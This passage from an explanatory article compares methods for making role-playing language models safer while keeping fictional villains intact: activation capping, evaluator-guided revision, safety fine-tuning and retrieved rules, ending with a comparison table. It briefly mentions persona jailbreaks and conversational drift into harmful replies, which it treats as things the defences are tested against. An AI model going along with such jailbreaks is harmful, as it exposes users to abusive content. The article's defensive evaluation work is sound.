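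Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre responses without degrading the models' abilities, both in drifting conversations and against jailbreaks that give the model a new persona. The distressed user's case resembles the gradual harm that profile filters are likely to miss.

For role-play, though, the cap has a drawback, because the axis measures distance from the assistant, which has little to do with morality. In Llama, narcissists and zealots are far from the assistant, but so are fools and procrastinators. In Qwen, poets and comedians are far from it too. A cap strict enough to restrain Moriarty would probably also restrain a harmless ghost or a wandering bard. In Qwen, "enigmatic" and "subversive" are among the traits furthest from the assistant, while "transparent" is near it. Models already tend to make schemers give away their secrets, and pulling them towards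 transparency would probably make that worse.

A developer might set a lower minimum for role-play, so that the cap acts only on extreme drift, or look for a direction that separates cruelty from kindness more directly. There are no published results for either approach with fictional villains. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* also reports that thresholds calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages, so a service with users in several languages would have to calibrate them separately for each language.

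### Revising the reply

The last chance to intervene is after the model has written its reply. Liu and colleagues, who measured how personas affect toxicity in Chinese models, also tried having a second model check the text. They reran the 1,000 cases where Qwen-Turbo's output was most toxic, using the same persona, instruction and social group.

This time an evaluator model checked whether each reply answered the prompt without harmful content and respected ethical principles. If not, the evaluator wrote feedback and Qwen-Turbo tried again, up to three times. The evaluator was Qwen-Turbo itself in one version and Baidu's Ernie-Character-8K in the other.

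The original outputs mostly had toxicity scores between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. After revision, the median was between 0.1 and 0.3. Self-evaluation often used all three attempts, while the Ernie version stopped earlier when the original reply was less toxic.

The reduction is large, but some of it would probably have happened without an evaluator. The researchers selected the most extreme results of a random process, and Qwen-Turbo would have written something milder in many of these cases if they had asked again. A fair comparison would include responses regenerated without an evaluator.

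The evaluator's criteria also don't cover fidelity to the character. A reply gets no credit for keeping Moriarty's threat to Watson, and the quickest way to meet the criteria is to make him polite. A developer could add a second criterion, as Liao and colleagues do when they rewrite failed replies, and ask for a version that removes the abuse but keeps the character's purpose.

Unlike the other methods here, revision works on the reply itself, so it doesn't matter whether an insult came from the profile, the character's name or the model's idea of how Caesar talked. But a single reply may take four drafts and several checks, and a user in the middle of a fast scene will notice the delay. Liu and colleagues also tested only one model. They measured toxicity, so their results don't show whether an evaluator would recognise calm, courteous and accurate instructions as harmful.

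### How the methods compare

None of these studies tests its method against a filtered profile, and their scores can't be ranked against each other. Liao and colleagues compare their results with SaRFT, and report that Kimi-K2 with guidance refuses jailbreaks at a rate 33 percentage points higher than Gemma-2-9B with SaRFT. But Kimi-K2 is roughly a hundred times larger, and it was already 17 points ahead without guidance.

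The table compares the methods with description filtering. A method can keep a villain's motives in the profile but still weaken them in his dialogue, so the fourth column covers both places.

| Method | Takes account of the request | Needs model weights | Keeps the villain's motives | Tested for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description filtering | No | No | No | Not on its own |
| Adaptive preferences | Yes | Yes, to train the model | In the profile, but may soften them in risky conversations | Questions on offensiveness and bias, and a small human comparison |
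| Safety-aware fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, to train the model | Yes, though with less of the most abrasive dialogue | Refusal of harmful requests and jailbreaks |
| Retrieved rules and examples | Yes | No | Yes | Refusal of harmful requests and jailbreaks |
| Activation capping | Indirectly, through the model's internal state | Yes, while the model runs | In the profile, but probably weakens the whole performance | Drifting conversations and persona jailbreaks, not fictional villains |
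| Evaluator-guided revision | Yes, and of the finished reply | No | In the profile, but may remove them from the reply | Toxicity of one model's 1,000 worst outputs |
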